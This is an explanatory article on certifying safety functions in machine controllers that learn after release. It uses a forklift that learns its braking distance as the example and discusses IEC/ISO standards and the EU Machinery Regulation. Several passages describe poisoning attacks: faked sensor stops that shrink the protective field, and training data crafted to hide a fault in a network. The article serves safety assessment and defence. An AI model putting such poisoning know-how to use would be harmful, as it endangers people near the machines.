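# Functional safety certification of machine controllers that keep learning from sensor data an attacker may falsify

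## Functional safety and controllers that keep learning

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks a beam, but it protects people only if a sensor, some logic and a brake all act in time. A steel fence around the press isn't part of functional safety because it protects people without any electronics. Engineers have well-established methods for showing that a control system will act when needed, but these methods were designed for systems whose behaviour stays fixed after it has been specified and tested. They don't fit as well when a controller keeps adjusting itself after delivery using data from its own sensors, especially if somebody can falsify that data.

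The difficulty arises, for example, with a driverless forklift that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A laser scanner on its front monitors a strip of floor ahead, called the protective field, and the forklift brakes when something enters it. The field must be at least as long as the forklift's stopping distance, which varies with the floor, the tyres and the load. This forklift uses data from its own stops to learn how well it brakes.

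### Hazards, risks and failures

The basic vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011), the Slovenian edition of the part that defines terms, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. For example, a moving truck is a hazard, and the risk combines the chance that it breaks somebody's leg with the severity of that injury. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe machine may still carry some risk.

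A safety function is a control system function whose failure would increase a risk. The designer defines one for each hazard that the controls must protect against. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives examples such as stopping a closing tool when a second person reaches into the danger zone. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance to the main machinery standard, the definition must include, among other things, the triggering event, the reaction and the time between the trigger and the safe state. On the forklift, the trigger is a person in the protective field, the reaction is braking, and the safe state is a standstill.

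Such a function can have random hardware failures or systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a transistor dies. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but experience with thousands of relays gives a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in how people specified, built, used or changed the system, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC (2022), an overview by the commission that publishes IEC 61508, lists wrong specifications, forgotten safety functions, software errors and modifications among the causes. Adding a second, identical channel protects well against a dead transistor but not against an error that both channels share.

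The overview also cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small, but the 20% figure should worry anyone who builds a learning machine, because learning keeps changing the machine after commissioning for as long as it runs.

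### The scales: PL, SIL and PFH

Machine builders mostly use two standards. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery* (2021), applies the approach of IEC 61508 to machines and grades by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 3. IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, but Hauke and colleagues say that machinery does not need it. They also report an international survey in which 90% of 715 respondents worked with ISO 13849-1.

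Behind both scales stands one quantity, the PFH, which is the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function per hour.

| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures, running day and night | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
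| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The bands and the SIL column follow Hauke and colleagues, who describe the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, and the years are calculated from the bands. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, ZVEI, is based on a draft of the current edition. It instead gives PL e no lower limit and PL b no corresponding SIL.

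A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. A fault that only stops the truck unnecessarily doesn't count. PL d therefore means at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average and, at the lower limit of the band, one per ten million. A million hours is 114 years, longer than any forklift lasts, so the rate is easier to understand for a fleet. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year, accumulates five million hours annually. Its owner should expect about five dangerous failures a year at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every two years at 10⁻⁷. Many of these would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the truck's way before the fault is found.

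The figure covers only random hardware failures, because engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components, the structure of the circuit and the quality of its self-tests. Systematic failures cannot in general be given a probability, as IEC 61508 itself states. For these, the standards prescribe working methods such as reviews, tests and documentation, with stricter demands at higher levels. A manufacturer that has met all the requirements of IEC 61508 may then claim the target figure for the function as a whole. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure probability is worth nothing if the designers have overlooked something fundamental. A wrong belief about how well a truck brakes is an oversight of that sort, since the truck can start to brake too late even when every relay is working.

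### Who assesses what

The manufacturer does most of the work. It assesses the risks, decides which safety functions the machine needs and at what level, builds them, validates them (checks that they suit the machine and meet the specification) and declares that the machine conforms to the law. The people who wrote the safety software must not validate it. According to ZVEI, IEC 62061 requires an independent person to do this at every SIL, though a company with a sufficiently separate department can use its own staff.

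A test house is an outside laboratory that examines a product against a standard and may issue a certificate. The bodies that write the standards don't do this. According to a notice in SIST's edition of IEC 61508, the IEC does not attest conformity and leaves certification to independent organisations. Many certificates exist because a customer wants one, and the two machinery standards, as ZVEI points out, don't require a manufacturer to have its application software certified separately.

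A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by law. The Machinery Directive of 2006 lists logic that performs safety functions among the products that get special treatment. Hauke and colleagues explain that a manufacturer who follows the officially listed standards may assess such a product itself. Otherwise, a notified body examines a specimen or approves the manufacturer's quality system. The Machinery Regulation, the directive's successor, also sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

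### A forklift that learns to brake

Suppose the truck drives at v = 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. Its scanner and controller need t = 0.3 s to react, and during that time it rolls on at full speed. Then it brakes with a deceleration a, which is 2 m/s² on a dry floor and 1.5 m/s² on a wet one. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

This gives 0.6 m + 1.0 m = 1.6 m on the dry floor and 0.6 m + 1.33 m = 1.93 m on the wet floor. The example leaves out the margins that real trucks need for measurement error and worn brakes.

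The difference of 33 cm matters. If the truck sets its field to 1.6 m and then drives onto a wet patch, and somebody steps in at the far edge of the field, the truck has one metre left to brake after the reaction time. At 1.5 m/s², it slows only from 2 m/s to 1 m/s over that metre, so it hits the person at half its original speed. The specification has the same problem, since the time from trigger to standstill is 1.3 s on the dry floor and 1.63 s on the wet one.

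ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for determining how reliable this function has to be, based on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The table that ZVEI reproduces from the draft treats escape as impossible above about 1 m/s, and the truck travels at twice that speed. With severe injury and only occasional exposure, the tree therefore leads to PL d. If a standard for the particular type of machine sets its own requirement, that standard takes precedence, according to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023).

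A conventional engineer would measure the worst floor, fix the field at 1.93 m and live with the extra 33 cm on dry days. That is safe, and it is also annoying. In a narrow aisle a longer field catches more rack posts and parked pallets, so the truck stops for nothing. This is the ordinary commercial reason to let it learn. The loop runs as follows:

1. **Sensor.** During each stop, sensors on the wheels measure the speed at which braking began and the distance the truck then covered. From 2 m/s and 1.33 m the truck computes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s².
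2. **Data store.** A memory keeps the sample, either on the truck or on a server that collects samples from the whole fleet.
3. **Update rule.** A program combines the old estimate of a with the new sample. A simple rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way: new = old + 0.1 × (sample − old).
4. **New parameters.** The result replaces the old value in the controller. The forklift has one learned parameter with an obvious meaning. A neural network can have millions, and an inspector can't read much off any one of them.
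5. **Action.** The controller calculates the length of the field from the new value, and the truck brakes when something enters it. That stop produces the next sample.

The last step feeds the first, so the current parameters influence which data arrive next. A truck with a long field stops often and learns quickly, while one with a short field may go a long time without a useful sample.

The loop can also be wrong even when no one has falsified the data. Suppose the estimate starts at a = 2 m/s² and the floor then floods. After one wet stop, the estimate is 1.95 m/s² and the field is 1.63 m long. After ten, the estimate is 1.67 m/s² and the field is 1.79 m long, still 14 cm too short. A rule that updates the estimate faster would close the gap sooner, but it would also give a single bad measurement more weight.

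### Kinds of learning after release

People use the word "learning" for arrangements that differ a lot in what an assessor can examine. A frozen model's parameters don't change after the manufacturer releases it. The forklift's maker could record a thousand stops on a test track, compute a from them, and ship every truck with that number. Although machine learning produced the number, it behaves like any other constant in the software, so somebody can test exactly what will run. The weakness of a frozen model is that it doesn't adapt as the floor changes.

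With periodic retraining, the trucks send data about their stops to the maker, who computes a new value about once a month and sends it out as an update. Between updates, each truck runs a frozen model. Each version is dated, and a person can review and reject it before the trucks use it.

Updating during operation removes that moment unless the designers deliberately put one back. Each truck changes its own value after each stop, so two trucks that left the factory identical will differ within a day if one of them works near the loading dock, where rain blows in. Periodic retraining and updating during operation both make the forklift an adaptive controller, meaning that its learned parameters keep changing after it enters service. But an approval procedure that suits monthly versions may have no stable version to assess when a new one appears every few minutes.

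The purpose of the learned value matters just as much. Hauke and colleagues divide a machine's control system into the parts that perform safety functions and the rest, usually much the larger share, which only runs normal operation. The two aren't always in separate hardware. ISO notes that a safety-related part may also carry out operational functions, and that its standard covers only what is safety-related. If the forklift uses its estimate of a to decide when to slow down for a pallet rack, the estimate optimises production, and an error causes a delay or a dented rack. If it uses the same estimate, from the same code, to set the length of the protective field, the estimate has become part of a safety function, and an error can cause someone to lose a leg.

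Production learning can still affect safety. A truck that learns faster routes through busier aisles will need its stop function more often. Some safety circuits depend on testing themselves at least 100 times as often as they are needed, a condition that DGUV describes for one common type of circuit. A route planner could cause a truck to violate that condition without changing the safety software.

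### What would the certificate cover?

An attacker can make the forklift misjudge a situation in two ways. In evasion, false input causes the current controller to make a wrong decision immediately, for instance by hiding a person from the scanner. In poisoning, false input such as a series of faked stops enters the learning data and changes later decisions.

Suppose a test house certifies the truck on a Monday, when its estimate of a is 2.0 m/s². By Friday, after some rain, the estimate has fallen to 1.7 m/s². If the certificate covered the truck with Monday's estimate, it became invalid when the truck first braked in the wet and updated that estimate. The certificate could instead cover the update rule, which hasn't changed. But under the same rule, the truck will behave differently depending on the data it receives, and an attacker may have supplied some of that data.

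Another candidate is a range of permitted values, say from 1.5 to 2.0, within which the manufacturer has shown in advance that the truck is safe. But 2.0 is correct on a dry floor and dangerous on a wet one, so the range is of little use unless someone also shows that the truck can detect which floor it is on. Alternatively, the test house could certify only a separate stop function that doesn't learn, and leave the learning to production. The field would then return to 1.93 m, and the truck would stop for rack posts again.

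## Why machinery standards assume fixed behaviour

Assessors know how to issue a certificate for the forklift as it stood on Monday. The maker may change the truck later, but under the standards every change brings work with it, and a controller that updates itself after each stop skips that work. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A safety claim concerns a specified item: certain hardware, running certain software, used within stated limits.
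2. The evidence for the claim comes from tests and analyses of one version of that item.
3. Anyone who changes the item must work out what the change affects (an impact analysis) and then repeat the verification that it touches, meaning the checks that the work meets its requirements.
4. A learning controller changes without anybody doing either.
5. So after its first update, the evidence no longer supports the claim.

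The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a change.

### Where the premises come from

Under ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing and reducing a machine's risks, the designer first sets the machine's limits, such as its intended use, the space it moves in and its service life. If the assessment shows that a risk needs a safety function, the designer turns to ISO 13849-1. ISO explains that a performance level in this standard grades the ability of the control system to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". The 2023 edition has sections on writing the function's specification, reviewing it and validating it. The forklift's PL d therefore applies to one stop function on the floors that its designer foresaw, and not to the same truck in a cold store with ice on the ground.

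IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, covers versions in more detail. CASS (2023), a template for assessors from the CASS Scheme Association, paraphrases its clauses as a checklist. Anyone who wants to reuse certified software must check that the release number and configuration on the certificate match their copy. Test results must identify the exact software revision, the date and the testers. Developers must be able to rebuild any earlier version, and they keep master copies for as long as the software is in service.

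If 1,000 learning trucks each make 200 stops a day, the fleet produces 200,000 new braking values daily. A log could easily hold them all, which would satisfy the record-keeping requirement, but it would contain no test results because nobody has tested the values.

The rules on change are stricter. IEC 61508-3 (IEC, 2010) has separate clauses on software modification and software verification. In the CASS version, a modification starts with an authorised request that states the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then identifies which part of the software to change and which development stage the team must return to. After the change, the team verifies all changed and affected modules, revalidates the complete system and runs regression tests to check that what worked before still works.

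The template treats even a change to a compiler's optimisation settings as a significant modification, subject to the full procedure. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and these settings make the resulting program run faster without changing the source code.

Field experience is a possible substitute for the tests, since IEC 61508 allows a "proven in use" argument for existing software, based on how long it has run and which faults have appeared. According to CASS, the developer must show that the earlier use resembles the planned use, and must justify with numbers any pooling of hours from several versions. The fleet from the previous section collects five million hours a year, but those hours are spread over many braking values, and hours on a dry floor are weak evidence about behaviour on a wet one.

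The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) warns that continuously improving a model undermines verification and validation, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from the rigorously tested behaviour. It adds that continued learning can give too much weight to common data and too little to rare but critical conditions.

The forklift's update rule has this weakness. If one stop in twenty happens on a wet floor, the estimate of the deceleration a settles on average at 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.975 m/s², which gives a field of 1.61 m. That is about right for a dry floor but 32 cm too short for a wet one.

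### Software that may already vary

Assessors already accept safety functions with adjustable values, so the argument looks too strong. ISO 13849-1 has a section on "software based manual parameterization", which means that a person sets safety values through a configuration tool, as when an installer draws a scanner's protective field on a laptop. The section covers what can influence the parameters, how to verify the tool and how to document the result.

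IEC 61508-3 also allows settings to vary within specified limits. According to the CASS template, if configuration data express part of the safety requirements, the specification must state the permitted range and the authorised combinations of values. The developers verify the software for that range, so an installer can choose a value within it without changing the software. CASS lists "teaching/learning" among the operating modes that a validation plan should cover, although teaching a robot its path ends before the robot starts work. The template currently has no assessment requirements for the clause on software configured by data for a particular application, and refers instead to suitable training and competence.

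The word "manual" matters because a person chose the value and could check the field by walking into it, whereas nobody does that after each of the forklift's stops.

A bolder objection is that the learning controller hasn't changed at all, because its update rule is still the same code. Only a stored number differs, and every controller has stored numbers. A lift controller, for example, stores the current floor, and updating that value doesn't require a modification request. On this view, the certified item is the code together with every state the code can reach.

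This objection is right in principle, but it comes at a price, because the evidence must then cover every one of those states. For the forklift, that is possible. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each sample amounts to

new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × sample

so the new value always lies between the old one and the sample. If the estimate starts between 1.5 and 2.0 and the code rejects every sample outside that range, the estimate can never leave it. This holds for any sequence of stops, including faked ones. If the controller rounds the estimate to two decimals, it can take only 51 values, and a tester can check the field that the software calculates for each of them in an afternoon. An update then moves the truck from one verified state to another, and the evidence doesn't lapse.

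Those tests show that the software calculates the right field for each value of a, but not that a suits the floor under the truck. To guarantee a long enough field on every foreseen floor without trusting the samples, the maker must cap a at 1.5. The truck could then still learn to lengthen its field on a floor that is worse than expected, but never to shorten it below 1.93 m. This learning function could be certified, but it would not give the warehouse owner the extra aisle room it was meant to provide.

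With more parameters, the checking soon gets out of hand. Suppose each parameter has 51 possible values and each test takes a minute:

| Parameters | Combinations | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 minutes |
| 3 | 132,651 | about 3 months |
| 5 | 345,025,251 | about 656 years |

Engineers don't always need to test every value. A lower value of a always gives a longer field, so they can verify the whole range with a short proof and a few test values. The number of parameters therefore matters less than whether engineers can use the tested values to show what happens at the untested ones. They usually can't do this for a large neural network. They can easily keep each of a million weights between two limits, but they can't easily predict how the network will behave throughout that range.

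TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes much the same distinction. Existing safety standards can apply to a model if engineers set its parameters by hand or can analyse and verify the learned ones afterwards. For parameters too complex for people to understand, the document calls for different approaches and describes this as a major challenge.

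The same text explains why an impact analysis works badly on a network. In conventional software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that it doesn't interfere with the others. When developers add training data to reduce one risk, the data may also alter how the network handles other risks, so a change may affect the whole network.

A maker who calls learning a mere change of state is also asking the assessor to accept a great deal of state, although IEC 61508-3 favours software that keeps very little. The standard lists keeping little or no state as a design technique, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes this technique as "not appropriate" for AI elements.

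Protections for stored parameters can also miss false sensor data. The CASS template requires these parameters to be protected against invalid, out-of-range or untimely values, unauthorised changes and corruption. Suppose an attacker fakes the wheel-sensor data on a wet floor so that each stop seems to have a deceleration of 2.0 m/s². The resulting estimate is within its range, arrives on time and is stored uncorrupted by code that has permission to write it. The field is still too short, even though all of these protections work. The template also calls for security requirements covering malevolent action, but their content comes from separate security standards.

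A fixed value is not automatically safe. TR 5469 warns that a model can perform worse after release because a season changes or somebody fits a new type of sensor. Suppose the conventional truck has its field fixed at 1.93 m, and its tyres wear until it brakes at only 1.3 m/s² in the wet. It then needs 2.14 m, so its field is 21 cm too short although no parameter has changed. Conventional engineering deals with this through margins and maintenance. The five-step argument shows when a change to the controller invalidates the evidence, but it does not cover changes outside the controller.

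### AI in the tables of IEC 61508

People often cite a more direct obstacle in IEC 61508-3, whose tables rate techniques for each SIL. The software architecture table has rows for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "Dynamic reconfiguration". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the AI row as advice against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software less predictable and harder to understand and test. It describes IEC 62061, the machinery standard, as equally rigid. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), IEC 61508-3 neither recommends AI fault correction nor advises against it. The forklift's PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so its stop function would fall under the unfavourable rating.

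"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, but a developer who uses such a technique has to justify it to the assessor. The row also covers less than its reputation suggests. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the accompanying explanation, which is about AI that predicts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance and supervision. The explanation describes AI as "very efficient" for this, since developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That sounds like earlier rule-based expert systems, and IEC notes that the 2010 edition revises one from 1998. A program that estimates how well a truck brakes isn't correcting a fault in the controller, so the row doesn't clearly apply to it.

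Dynamic reconfiguration comes closer. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* takes it to mean a control system that rearranges itself in response to a fault. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also counts repeated learning. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 says that an individual robot dynamically reconfigures its weights when it learns, whereas regular updates go through a managed process. On that reading, the row would cover a forklift that learns after each stop but not a fleet that receives a new value every month.

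Both rows may change. TR 5469 lists them as under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3, in line with the work of the ISO and IEC group on AI and functional safety.

Even if a maker relied on a favourable reading of two rows, the rest of the standard would still apply. *AI at work* points out that IEC 61508 doesn't address the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones. The standards first assign a SIL and then use it to select measures against software faults. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that this method can hardly carry over to machine learning. They propose assurance cases instead, in which the maker sets out a structured argument that a particular system is safe and supports each claim with evidence.

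That diagnosis seems right for a neural network but too pessimistic for the forklift's single number, because the usual measures still catch ordinary mistakes in the code around it.

### What ISO/TR 22100-5 leaves out

ISO/TR 22100-5, a short technical report, explains how to apply the risk assessment of ISO 12100 to machines that use machine learning. According to ISO (2021), machine learning had not been a subject of machinery safety before this report. One example without safety implications is a packaging robot that learns to arrange pieces of different sizes on a pallet, within a set size and weight. The catalogue entry for CEN's European edition (2022) also gives an example with safety implications, driverless vehicles that work without fences around them.

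The report's scope excludes machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits, with possibly unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI in safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of a control system. Either exclusion is enough on its own. If the forklift uses its braking estimate only to slow down for pallet racks, the report covers that use as long as the estimate is kept between 1.5 and 2.0. If the estimate sets the protective field, the report doesn't cover it, however tight the limits are.

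The report also describes learning as two stages, training and then autonomous operation. A frozen model fits that description, but a truck that updates its estimate after every stop is still training while it operates.

### The scheme in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers topics that the machinery report does not. Its scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

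It gives an example classification along two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes the role of the AI in the system. The table below applies the levels to the forklift.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the forklift | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | The learned braking value sets the protective field | No |
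| A2 | In the safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | A learned estimate alerts a technician to worn brakes | No |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Learning software calculates a fixed braking value before release | No |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function without automated decisions | Learning software helps to develop a brake-wear display | No |
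| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Learned routes change how often the truck stops for people | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer learns to predict battery wear | Possible |

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how well people can develop and review the AI. Class I covers AI for which existing functional safety standards are sufficient. Class II AI needs requirements and methods beyond those standards, and engineers can identify them. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient. For Class III at levels A1 to C, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that no suitable set of properties and methods was known at the time of publication. At level D, the existing safety concepts apply regardless of class.

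One product can contain components of several classes. The forklift's single braking value would probably belong to Class I, since an engineer can analyse it and check the results. A network that estimates how slippery the floor is from camera images would belong to Class II at best, while the ordinary program libraries it runs on could still be Class I.

The last column of the table comes from two notes to the scheme. They allow only offline learning during development at levels A1 to C, and learning in operation is possible only at level D. These limits apply to every class, so even the forklift's fully checked Class I value may not update itself at A1. Monthly retraining fits better, because the maker retrains offline and can verify the new value before release.

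TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. A warehouse route planner that learns busier routes does this, even though it never touches the brakes, and under the notes it is still not allowed to learn in operation. For the planner to reach level D, its maker would have to separate it from the safety function and control its behaviour well enough that it has no effect on that function. A fixed limit on traffic through aisles where people walk might help, but an assessor would have to decide whether it was enough.

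Other passages in TR 5469 are less strict than the notes. One says that systems which change their own behaviour can deviate from their specification and are difficult to validate, so their use at levels A to C calls for very careful consideration, but it doesn't rule that use out. Another, on modification, mentions "explicitly planned continuous changes" and suggests that the safety plan include a protocol for changing the model, with the actions to take in each case. The report doesn't reconcile these statements. An assessor who approved learning at A1 would break no requirement of TR 5469, but could hardly cite its scheme in support.

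The document also notes that a machine that explores in order to learn has to stay safe while it does so, which limits the data it can collect about unsafe conditions. The forklift can't try out a field that is too short, so it will learn from few stops that come close to being dangerous.

### False input in TR 5469

TR 5469 divides malicious input into two kinds. Some inputs break the execution of the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer, and ordinary IT security standards deal with those. Others make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs as written. Following best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems isn't sufficient for this second kind, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. Faked stops belong to the second kind, since nothing on the truck crashes or reports a fault.

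Most of the discussion concerns evasion, such as tiny calculated changes to an image or stickers on an object that lead a network to misread a scene. The suggested defences include training the network on such examples and filtering the input. According to the text, these defences have limits, and two of the filters it names, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios.

The document gives poisoning much less space. It warns that an attacker can design the training data so that a network behaves correctly on normal tests but contains a hidden fault. It recommends controlling where data come from and who has access to them, removing unused parts of the network, and retraining on a protected local data source. This is sensible advice for training that takes place in an office and then ends, but a forklift that learns after each stop keeps training throughout its working life, using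 data from its wheel sensors.

TR 5469 allows a maker in some cases to omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That exemption wouldn't cover the forklift, whose most likely victim is a passer-by. The document also notes that properties that resist attacks can conflict with those that serve functional safety. On the forklift, for example, a filter that rejects any sample far from the current estimate would stop a crude attack, but it would also reject the genuine sample from the first stop on a wet floor, which is the one the truck most needs.

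TR 5469 covers only how to achieve functional safety in the presence of AI-specific threats, not how to control malicious action. It gives no method for calculating how far a given amount of false data could move a learned parameter.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The next document in the series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report it can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. National standards bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of part 3, and its text can still change. For the forklift's maker, the most important provision in the finished specification will be the one on learning in operation. If the restriction to level D, now a note in an example table, becomes a requirement, a truck that adjusts its own protective field after every stop could not conform.

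## What EU law requires of machines that change their own behaviour

A maker can depart from ISO and IEC documents if it finds another way to build a safe machine, but it must follow the law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Anyone who sells a machine in the EU must then make sure that it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. These mostly set objectives, such as that an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and leave the technical means to the maker. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

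### Which learning machines need an outside assessor

Annex I determines who checks a machine. It doesn't list driverless forklifts, so the maker of an ordinary one does its own assessment. Part B of the annex lists products such as presses, devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Their makers may also assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part A has six categories, and these always need a notified body. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated nail guns. Items 5 and 6 concern machine learning:

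- Item 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving".
- Item 6 covers machinery with built-in systems of that kind, if nobody has sold those systems separately.

Learning brake software falls under item 5 if a specialist firm sells it to several forklift makers, and under item 6 if a forklift maker writes it for its own trucks. Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system and not the whole truck, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). This limit is awkward for the forklift, because whether the learned value is right depends on the tyres, the brakes and the floor.

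The maker can choose among three procedures, and each fits a learning truck badly in its own way:

| Procedure | What the notified body does | Difficulty with a truck that learns after each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, followed by the maker's own production control | Examines a specimen or design that later trucks must match | The trucks match it on delivery but may differ from it a day later |
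| Full quality assurance | Approves and monitors the maker's system for design and production | The system must also control learning that happens at the customer's site |
| Unit verification | Examines each truck individually | A fleet of 1,000 trucks needs 1,000 examinations, each valid for the truck as it was that day |

A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, which the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery counts from the date of issue. A truck that updated its braking estimate at each of 200 stops a day would do so up to 365,000 times before the certificate expired.

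### Uncertain methods as a reason for listing

The Commission can add categories to Annex I, remove them or move them between the two parts. Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

1. No harmonised standards or equivalent specifications cover the relevant requirements.
2. Risks remain after the maker's protective measures, and similar serious accidents keep happening.
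3. Makers repeatedly misapply the existing standards, and market surveillance hasn't fixed this.
4. The existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new type of machine or technology.

The fourth condition, point (d) in the article, can be met without any accidents having happened. That is sensible for learning controllers because the Commission otherwise relies heavily on accident data from at least the preceding four years, and there can't be much of that for a new technology.

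Legislators put items 5 and 6 in the annex themselves, so Article 6(7) isn't formally the reason for their listing, but it does affect whether they stay in Part A. If engineers agreed on a method for calculating how far bad data can move a learned controller, and a harmonised standard adopted it, the first and fourth conditions would no longer apply. The category could then move to Part B, where self-assessment is possible. Until then, the forklift's maker needs a notified body to assess a single number with 51 possible values, mainly because nobody knows how to do the same analysis for a neural network with millions of weights.

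### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after release, while the wide reading also covers frozen models, which have stopped learning, because machine learning produced their behaviour. A lot of money depends on which reading applies, since most of the machine learning that companies sell is frozen.

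Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports the wide reading in a post arguing that the regulation is about what a system can do rather than when it learned. Its example is a neural network with fixed parameters that monitors factory equipment for anomalies. The network responds to patterns that nobody programmed it to recognise, and Intertek thinks this makes it as unpredictable as the law assumes. The company cites "expert interpretations" without naming any. It also describes the relevant capability as the ability to adapt, which a frozen network doesn't have. Such a network only responds to new input, as a thermostat does. Intertek also sells help with complying with the regulation, and the wide reading would bring it more customers.

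The argument for the narrow reading rests on the wording. "Self-evolving" suggests that the machine changes itself, but a developer runs and then stops the training of a frozen model. A frozen model also stops evolving before it is sold, whereas Annex III requires the maker to consider hazards that may arise from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, as far as the maker can foresee them when it first sells the machine.

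A better argument for the wide reading than Intertek's is that if uncertain risk assessment is a reason for outside checks, that reason applies to a large frozen network nearly as much as to one that is still learning. TR 5469 similarly classifies AI technology by how well people can develop and review it, and a frozen network can still fall into Class II or III.

But the wide reading is hard to justify for very simple methods. Suppose the forklift's maker records a thousand stops on a test track, fits a line through the data and ships every truck with the resulting braking value. Fitting a line is a textbook method of machine learning, though engineers also used to do it with graph paper. If the wide reading requires a notified body to assess this truck, it does so because of a constant that an engineer could have measured by hand and typed in without any outside assessment.

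The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the wide one better serves the purpose. A maker with a frozen neural network in its stop function would take a real commercial risk by planning on self-assessment. For the single braking constant, the narrow reading seems clearly right.

The Commission's official guide could help, although it won't be binding. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, recorded in April that it would approve the guide chapter by chapter if necessary. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells compliance software, reports that four draft chapters came out on 19 October 2026 and that the expert group approved them on 5 November. They cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not agreed on the drafts about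 AI safety functions, so the guide doesn't yet settle what "self-evolving" means.

### May a safety function learn?

The machine has to meet Annex III, whoever does the assessment. The most important passage for a learning controller is section 1.2.1, on control systems. Point (d) requires the maker to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also prohibits the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". This prohibition expressly covers the machine's learning phase.

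Read strictly, this bans learning inside safety functions, because the failure of a safety function by definition increases a risk, so any change to one could be hazardous. A more lenient reading is that the machine may make changes that could not lead to hazardous situations, since the legislators would not have needed that condition if they had wanted to ban all self-made changes. The same section's warning against parameters that change "in an uncontrolled way" also suggests that controlled changes are acceptable.

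Annex I also complicates the strict reading of point (d). Items 5 and 6 require a notified body to assess self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions. If "self-evolving" means learning after release, and point (d) bans such learning, then the law requires an assessment that the products it covers can never pass. The strict reading therefore makes sense only if "self-evolving" also includes frozen models, which would then fill the two categories. Anyone who prefers the narrow reading of "self-evolving" has to accept that safety functions may learn to some extent after release.

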